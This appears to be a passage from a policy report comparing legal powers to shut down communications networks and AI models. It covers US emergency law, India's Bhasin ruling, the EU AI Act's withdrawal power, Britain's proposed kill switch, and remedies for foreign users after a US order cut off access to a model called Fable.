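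Presidents have used these powers mainly in wartime. Under an earlier law, the Post Office ran the country's telephone and telegraph systems for a year from the summer of 1918. The 1934 act at first covered only radio, and President Roosevelt invoked it three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress added wires in January 1942, and *Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942) set out how the government would use, control or close them. Most commercial broadcasters stayed in private hands. Notes in the U.S. Code show that President Truman revoked the radio order in February 1947, about a year and a half after the war ended.

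Truman used the radio power again in 1951 for a plan called CONELRAD. If Soviet bombers approached, most stations would go silent so that the pilots could not navigate by their signals, and the rest would broadcast official news on two frequencies. The plan showed that an emergency power to silence stations can be public, since the government announced it in advance and manufacturers marked the two frequencies on radio dials.

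No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, and it is unclear how far the law would allow it. Mobile phones connect by radio, so the section's looser rule for radio might cover the way most people get online. FEMA already treats the section as a basis for regulating mobile companies' support for emergency alerts, in its *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*. The usual complaint is that the president can act without approval from Congress, as the title of JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) puts it. In 2020 Senator Rand Paul, who later blocked Kennedy's AI bill, and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to amend the section, but it did not pass.

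Section 706 would be a crude tool against an AI company. A president could perhaps close the cables into a data centre, but that would also cut off every other service running there.

### The internet "kill switch" bill

In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a more precise power. Under their Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, the president could declare a "national cyber emergency" if an attack threatened systems whose failure would be catastrophic, such as power grids. The Department of Homeland Security could then order the owners of those systems to take emergency measures. The department would have to choose the least disruptive measures that would work, and the measures would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed them. The Senate's homeland security committee amended the bill so that measures could not last more than 120 days unless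 Congress approved.

The sponsors correctly argued that the bill's powers would be narrower than those in section 706. But critics called it an internet "kill switch", and Lieberman reinforced that name by saying on television that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. A later draft gave critics another reason to object by barring courts from reviewing which systems the government put on its list.

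On January 28, 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's main internet providers went offline within minutes of one another on the government's orders and stayed off for five days. Politicians elsewhere had to promise never to seek such a power at home, according to *Internet Shutdowns*, a study by Google's Jigsaw unit. The three senators made the same promise, and in February they reintroduced their bill as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, with court review of the list and a clause stating that no official could shut down the internet, even under section 706.

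The new bill never reached a vote. Egypt's internet shutdown had made any emergency power over networks hard to defend, and business groups also opposed federal security standards. Lieberman and Collins dropped the emergency power from their next bill, but a Senate filibuster still blocked the bill in August 2012.

Opponents of the kill switch bill defeated it, but Section 706, which should have worried them more, is still in force. It lacks the bill's 30-day limit, its duty to choose the least disruptive measure and its ban on shutting down the internet. If Congress rejects every AI shutdown bill and leaves export law alone, the government will similarly keep its existing powers without new safeguards.

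### Procedure 303

The government already had another way to cut off service when the senators were debating theirs. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials cut mobile service in four New York tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public, which caused confusion when people needed their phones. In March 2006, a federal communications body approved Standard Operating Procedure 303, a protocol for shutting down and restoring mobile networks, mainly to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone.

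State homeland security advisers or federal officials decide to cut service, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. A federal coordinating centre then asks a fixed "series of questions" to check whether the shutdown is necessary. The protocol relies on phone companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Midpage's case summary of *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015).

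In July 2012, EPIC asked Homeland Security for the protocol and the questions. It took three and a half years to get a final answer:

1. In August 2012 the department said it could find no such records.
2. EPIC sued in February 2013. The department then found the document, but blacked out most of it.
3. In November 2013 a trial judge ordered its release. The department had argued that publication could endanger people near a bomb, and the judge wanted it to identify who was at risk more specifically.
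4. In February 2015 the appeals court in Washington reversed that decision. It held that the law protects "any individual", so the department did not have to say who.
5. The department released a less redacted version that July, and in January 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The department's best argument was that attackers who read the protocol could impersonate officials or get around the checks. That is a good reason to hide passwords and telephone numbers, but a weaker one to hide the questions that officials must answer before they cut off a city's phones. Outsiders need those questions to judge whether the standard is sensible.

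A shutdown in San Francisco shows why the standard matters. In July 2011, a police officer for the city's rail system, BART, shot and killed a homeless man, which led to protests. When protesters planned another demonstration in August, BART cut mobile service in four stations for three hours. There is no sign that it used the federal protocol, and no bomb was involved. Two years later, California passed a law that generally requires officials to get a court order before they interrupt communications. In an extreme emergency, they can act first but must apply to a judge within hours.

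### Counting internet shutdowns

Elsewhere, such shutdowns have become routine. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The digital-rights organisation Access Now and a coalition of more than 366 groups compiled the count from technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts.

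Armed conflict accounted for 125 of the shutdowns, and protests or political instability accounted for 64. Another 12 happened around elections, and 11 were meant to stop cheating in exams. Outside India, where the law requires orders to be public, governments admitted to only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety.

The total includes 94 blocks on particular platforms such as WhatsApp, as well as missile strikes on power stations and attacks by hackers, so it is not a count of legal orders to companies. It also treats a whole exam season as one shutdown, so 52 separate cuts in Iraq count as six. Some shutdowns probably go unrecorded.

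Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* says that both democratic and autocratic governments use shutdowns, but gives no share for each. The democratic share depends almost entirely on India, which had 65 shutdowns and which some researchers no longer class as a full democracy. Indonesia, Panama, the United States and a few other countries usually classed as democracies had about ten in total. On this rough count, democracies had 24 per cent of all shutdowns if India is counted as a democracy and 3 per cent if it is not.

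The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* records 916 shutdowns over seven years, nearly half of them in India. Of the total, 71 per cent lasted a day or less, which is too short for almost any court to step in. Courts have ruled afterwards. In 2025, long after Senegal had restored internet access, a West African regional court held that the country had acted unlawfully in cutting it off.

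### India's *Bhasin* ruling

India is the best place to test whether legal limits on shutdowns work, because it has frequent shutdowns, written rules and a Supreme Court ruling on how to apply them. On August 4, 2019, officials cut off phones and internet in Jammu and Kashmir as the national government prepared to end the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, went to court six days later because her journalists could not work.

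Rules from 2017 already required a senior official to give written reasons for a shutdown, and a committee to review it within five working days. But the government did not show the court all its orders. It first claimed they were privileged, then produced a sample and said the rest were too numerous and changed too often. It also argued that it had to block everything because it could not block only some websites.

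On January 10, 2020, the Supreme Court of India (2020) rejected both excuses. Accepting the second, it said, would give the government a "free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time. The court set these limits:

- Officials must publish every order, so that people can challenge it.
- An order must be proportionate. Officials need a legitimate goal and evidence, and have to use the least restrictive measure that would work.
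- Nobody can suspend the internet indefinitely, and the committee must review each suspension again every seven working days.

The court told officials to review their own orders instead of restoring the service itself, partly because it had not seen all the orders and could not tell which were still in force. The government therefore benefited from withholding the orders. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, criticise the court for giving the region's 12.5 million people no immediate relief. CPJ (2020) reported that, days later, mobile users in parts of Jammu could reach only essential sites such as banks, and people in Kashmir could not reach even those. When another group asked for full-speed mobile internet that May, the court left the decision to a committee of senior officials. Full speed returned in February 2021, after 550 days.

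Compliance elsewhere in India was poor. Human Rights Watch's *India Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023) counted 127 shutdowns outside Jammu and Kashmir in the three years after the ruling. Of the 18 states that ordered them, 11 did not publish their orders. In 37 cases the aim was to stop cheating in exams, which is hard to justify as a public emergency. An Indian parliamentary committee found in 2021 that there was no proof shutdowns had kept the public safe. According to The Hindu, it also found that no ministry kept a central record of shutdowns. Without one, nobody could check whether officials were following the ruling.

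Reviews of shutdown orders were also weak. Rajasthan admitted that its review committee did not meet and instead confirmed orders by circulating papers (Internet Freedom Foundation's *Revealed Rajasthan's review committee does not meet or review internet suspension orders*). Orders in Bihar blocked apps such as Google+ that no longer operated in India, which suggests that officials were copying an old list (Internet Society's *Unlawful Expansion of Internet Shutdown Powers in India*).

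In November 2024 the Indian government wrote some of the court's limits into new rules. Officials must publish each order, with its reasons and the area it covers, and no order can last more than 15 days. The legal group SFLC.in found in *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* that orders in Jammu and Kashmir had become more precise about places, times and types of network, but still gave the same vague reasons. SFLC.in reports that in December 2025 Odisha kept one district offline for a week through seven short orders and put none of them on its website. The same month, Assam issued an order with no end date under the law that the new rules had replaced.

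Most of this evidence comes from groups that campaign against shutdowns, and nobody can say how many shutdowns there would have been without the ruling. But Rajasthan's own admission doesn't depend on those groups, and anyone can check whether an order is online. The ruling seems to have improved the wording of some orders but not to have much changed when officials issue them. According to SFLC.in, the new rules set no penalty for officials who abuse the power, and the review committees consist only of other officials.

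### How far the comparison with AI goes

A communications network carries everyone's speech, including calls for an ambulance and videos of police violence. An AI model is one company's product, and most customers can find a substitute for most tasks. Cutting off a model therefore usually does less harm than cutting off a network, and is much less useful to a government that wants to hide a massacre or break up a protest. For these reasons, the 313 network shutdowns in 2025 are poor evidence that governments would withdraw AI models nearly as often.

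Officials would also have different reasons to misuse the power. They would gain little by silencing Fable's users, who could still complain elsewhere, but they could gain a lot from the company, as Anthropic's promises in June showed. Substitutes make this kind of misuse easier, because fewer people object. When Nepal banned 26 social media platforms in September 2025, mass protests made it lift the ban within four days, and the prime minister resigned soon after. More than 75 people died. Accountability shouldn't work that way, but a small AI developer's customers couldn't create nearly as much pressure.

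The lessons about procedure carry over better, because communications and AI shutdowns can both start with a private message from an official to a company that is afraid to refuse. India's experience suggests that failing to publish an order should have an automatic consequence. Congress could make an AI shutdown order binding only once officials have filed it with a court and published a short notice naming the model, the general reason and the end date. Technical details could stay sealed. The law would also have to protect a company that ignored an order until officials had taken these steps, since phone companies in India evidently obey unpublished orders.

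Odisha's seven orders show why Congress would also have to forbid repeat orders on the same facts. The reviewer also has to come from outside the department that issued the order. This is a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act, because a company would first appeal to the same Secretary who ordered the shutdown.

The Indian court's answer to the "all or nothing" argument applies almost directly to the events of June. A *Bhasin*-style test would have required Lutnick to find out, before he sent his letter, whether a narrower measure would work, such as the list of approved customers he later allowed for Mythos 5.

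## Powers in other countries, and users abroad who have no vote

Even if American law had included a *Bhasin*-style test, a customer in Lyon or Toronto might have had no way to make Lutnick apply it. The customer's own government could have done little to help. The European Union, Britain and China all have or are considering powers to take AI models away from users, but none of these powers could have restored access to Fable.

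### The European Union's withdrawal power

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

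The act sets out several steps that would normally come first:

1. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, to a risk.
2. The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider.
3. The AI Office can test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so.
4. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the case.

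The fourth step resembles the way the June dispute ended, except that the Commission would have to issue a formal decision rather than rely on a private letter. But Article 93 does not make the dialogue compulsory. It also requires "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk only when the Commission requests measures to reduce that risk. A request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the test is vaguest for the harshest measure. EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably also apply that test to a withdrawal.

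Providers also have the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. Officials must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. If they had sent Anthropic their reasons on the Friday of Lutnick's letter, the company would have had until June 26 to answer. In urgent cases officials can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

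A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. Suing does not suspend the decision, although the court's president can suspend it in urgent cases, and a full judgment usually takes more than a year. Customers are in a weaker position because they generally have to show that the decision affects them directly and in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A software firm in Madrid that lost access to a model along with thousands of other firms would probably fail that test, even though its owners can vote in European elections.

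The European Parliament helped to write the act but has no part in decisions to withdraw individual models, and Article 93 does not require the Commission to inform Parliament of them. Members can question commissioners afterwards. Their strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission, which takes two thirds of the votes cast and is too drastic for a dispute about one model.

No withdrawal under Article 93 is publicly known. The EU amended other parts of the act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the official text shows no amendment to this article.

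### Britain's argument over an off switch

Britain has no law written for shutting down AI. In an extreme case, ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act, under which emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them. Before the June order, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a dedicated power in an amendment to a cyber security bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

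The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The minister would have to report the order and the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but Parliament could not cancel the order by voting against it.

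Sobel's amendment has two provisions that the main American bills lack. Ministers would have to set out what a data centre must do before it could restart, and a court could award compensation. The amendment provides for an application to the High Court only after officials have themselves closed premises or turned off systems because an operator broke the rules. Melanie Ward, a Labour supporter of the amendment, told the Commons that any operator given an order would have an immediate right to High Court review, which the text does not provide. Ordinary judicial review would probably be available anyway.

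MPs debated the bill on June 16, four days after Lutnick's letter, and used his order to support two different arguments. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Ward cited the order as a sign of how dangerous the models had become and concluded that Britain needs its own switch. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited it as proof that a foreign government could derail Britain's plans for digital public services, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A British switch would not solve the problem Onwurah raised, and Sobel's would not have reached a model running on American servers.

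The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangers national security. The government could, for instance, order a hospital or power company to stop using an AI model and isolate it. The order would apply only to that organisation, so the developer could keep serving everyone else. That would do much less damage than a shutdown, but it would not stop an attacker using the same model.

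Sobel's amendment never came to a vote. MPs voted 255 to 77 against a separate proposal to make the government publish a strategy for reducing its reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

The government's position then wavered. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). A week later, the government rejected a new amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, for an emergency "kill switch". Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (*UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, LBC, 2026). That is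 a fair point about models hosted abroad, but a poor reason not to have a power over a data centre in London.

In October the government added an AI clause of its own. Smith warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that it would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refused, and that Parliament would have almost no time to examine it. Miller's *Cyber security* describes what appears to be the same clause more modestly, as a power to gather information after loss of control of an AI agent causes an incident. MPs did debate the clause in late November, but when Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, which suggests that officials had not settled how they would use it. On either reading, the clause is mainly about investigating AI companies, and Britain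 still has no dedicated shutdown power.

### China, South Korea and Australia

China's government has had a broader power since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. A company whose public AI service could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, which lets them keep a service off the market. Officials can later order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. They can also have a foreign service blocked inside China if it does not comply.

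These rules are not much vaguer on paper than "necessary and appropriate", but China has no one independent to apply them. A company can in principle sue a government agency, though the courts, like the regulator, work under the leadership of the Communist Party. No opposition party can call officials in for questioning, and newspapers cannot freely publish a leaked order as Bloomberg did with Lutnick's. A European official applying the same wording has to expect challenges in independent courts, questions from the opposition and leaks in the press.

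South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

Australia has had a stronger power since 2021. Its home affairs minister can authorise orders to the operators of critical infrastructure, including some data centres, during a serious cyber incident. The minister must first be satisfied that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, although the minister can issue another. The law was not designed for AI models and would cover one only if an incident involving the model affected that infrastructure. Its time limit is still a useful precedent, since Lutnick's letter set no time limit.

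### How other governments reacted to the June order

There is no public sign that allied governments had advance warning of Lutnick's letter. The European Commission said it was assessing the practical effects. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. If anything, Lutnick distinguished too little between foreign users, since a hospital in France needed the same licence as a military-intelligence unit in China.

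European politicians complained about depending on foreign technology. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could have it switched off overnight, according to *«Զարթոնքի կոչ». Եվրոպան արձագանքում է Anthropic-ի կողմից իր Fable 5* (2026), a collection of reactions on the Armenian news site mitk.am. In the same collection, Al Carns, who had just resigned as a British defence minister, complained that hospitals had been trying out the model until a foreign government turned it off. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, admitted that "we have rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves", according to Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*. Her government has a lot to lose, since it expects AI to save the public sector at least 50 million working hours by 2035.

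But Fable had been on sale for only three days. Most users could go back to the model they had used the week before, and probably few public services had come to depend on it. An order against a model that hospitals and tax offices had relied on for two years would do far more harm.

Commerce's June 26 list of approved users included only US institutions, so allied governments' security agencies did not regain access to Mythos 5 that day unless they had an undisclosed arrangement.

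It is hard to find a purchasing rule that any government changed because of the order. On November 17 the French National Assembly voted 464 to 64 for a cyber security bill that favors approved suppliers based in France, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). But the bill mainly brings EU rules into French law two years late, and it still has to go to a joint committee with the Senate. A British plan from August would let officials order essential services to drop risky suppliers, but it was aimed at suppliers tied to hostile states, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026), and few people would consider the United States a hostile state.

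Businesses had not changed much either. Analysts interviewed during the shutdown for Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* said that most European firms still cared more about performance than about where a system came from. The article's main examples are deals that Thales and Telefónica signed with an American cloud company in May, before the shutdown gave firms a reason to reconsider, so they provide little evidence of how firms behaved afterwards.

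### Why people abroad could not object

Unlike Americans, Germans could not respond to the order by voting against the president's party in November, and they also had less access to the courts. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the US Supreme Court repeated that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. A firm in Berlin therefore could not have used the free speech and due process arguments that Anthropic won with in California. It could have argued, as Legion did, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute, but export law makes that difficult even for an American company.

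The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone a decision might affect should in principle have a vote on it. He accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Hardly anyone wants Germans to vote on American export controls. But accountability in Bovens's sense would require only a forum that could question and judge American officials on behalf of people abroad.

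The American government can reasonably reply that every country decides what its companies may export, and that foreign customers chose a supplier that has to obey American law. People abroad also have an interest in some government being able to stop a dangerous model, because a model that can break into hospital networks can do it in any country. They share the harm if Washington fails to act.

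Officials outside the United States could also shut down systems that foreigners use. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market. Under his amendment, a minister could shut down a data centre there that also served customers in Dublin, then report only to the British Parliament. His definition of a system in use counts people in the United Kingdom and providers of essential services, but does not mention users elsewhere.

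### What the proposed remedies would give them

The table compares the main remedies by asking what would have happened to a user in Europe on June 12.

| Remedy | Who benefits | What they get | Would Fable have stayed available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of security reviews | Allied governments | Shared test results | No |
| Notice to allies | Allied governments and those they can tell | Some time to prepare | No |
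| Contract with the developer | Business customers | A refund or an older model | No |
| Copy of an American model on the customer's servers | The customer | A working model without updates | Probably, for that customer |
| Domestic or open-weight model | Anyone using it | A model outside American control | No, but users would have had that model |

Rasser proposes that allies recognise one another's security reviews, starting with the ten governments in an existing AI testing network. He would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Most allied agencies lack the computing power, security-cleared staff and access to models needed for a full review, so they would learn from shared reviews what they could not find out alone about American models. Companies would also avoid repeating tests in every country.

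This would give allies information but no say over restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet Britain still lost access to the model. Allies could gain a say only through common export controls, which Rasser leaves as a long-term goal, after recognition and shared test standards. He concedes that allies are avoiding American technology because they find American export decisions unpredictable. Recognising American reviews will not reassure them much while a secretary can still overrule those reviews in an afternoon.

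Advance notice would be easier to arrange. Even a day's warning would let a health ministry move its software to an older model. Officials would worry that if more people knew, someone might leak the news and prompt attackers to hurry, so they might tell only a few close allies. Some governments also would not know whom to pass the warning to. Onwurah has asked for years how much British departments depend on Amazon and Microsoft, and says that nobody in government keeps track.

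In a statement collected by the Science Media Center after the order and reported by The Decoder, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that Europe should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not secure access, because a company cannot promise to break the law. The customer might get its money back, or a guaranteed older model if the order did not cover that one. A treaty with the US government would offer more protection, but a president willing to order a shutdown might also be willing to break the treaty, which is presumably why Röttger wants the threats. The EU can make such threats, but Kenya or Uruguay would find it much harder.

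A large customer could instead ask for its own copy of the model. Anthropic showed in its case against the Pentagon that it cannot shut down the copy of Claude it supplies to the military, and a foreign government with a similar copy could keep using it after an American order. But export law covers sending weights abroad more clearly than any other part of the business, so the US government would probably have to approve the arrangement first. Running the model on an American company's servers in Europe is not enough, because Lutnick's letter covered any foreign person anywhere. A user in Munich would have lost Fable even if it had been running in Frankfurt.

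Domestic models are the only remedy that would leave shutdown decisions to officials whom European voters can remove. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models because American ones can disappear at any time for opaque reasons. Röttger does not believe Europe could match Mythos or Fable. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, thinks the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need to catch up. A European model would also need chips from abroad, mostly American designs made in Taiwan, so Washington would still have some control over how quickly Europe could build.

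However, a weaker model may be enough for much of the work. A town hall does not need the best hacking model to sort applications, and it can download an open-weight model today and keep it. Matthias Hein, also in Tübingen, warns that companies may stop releasing such models, and he wants Europe to have several providers of its own. Security teams would lose most from a shutdown, because they need the strongest model to find flaws before attackers do.

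Congress could do more for users abroad than their own governments can. A shutdown statute could exempt users in allied countries unless the evidence behind an order concerned them, require the government to publish its reasons, and let foreign customers join the court case. Foreigners would still have no vote, so supporters in Congress would have to persuade colleagues whose voters would benefit little directly. Their best argument would probably be that American companies want to keep selling abroad.
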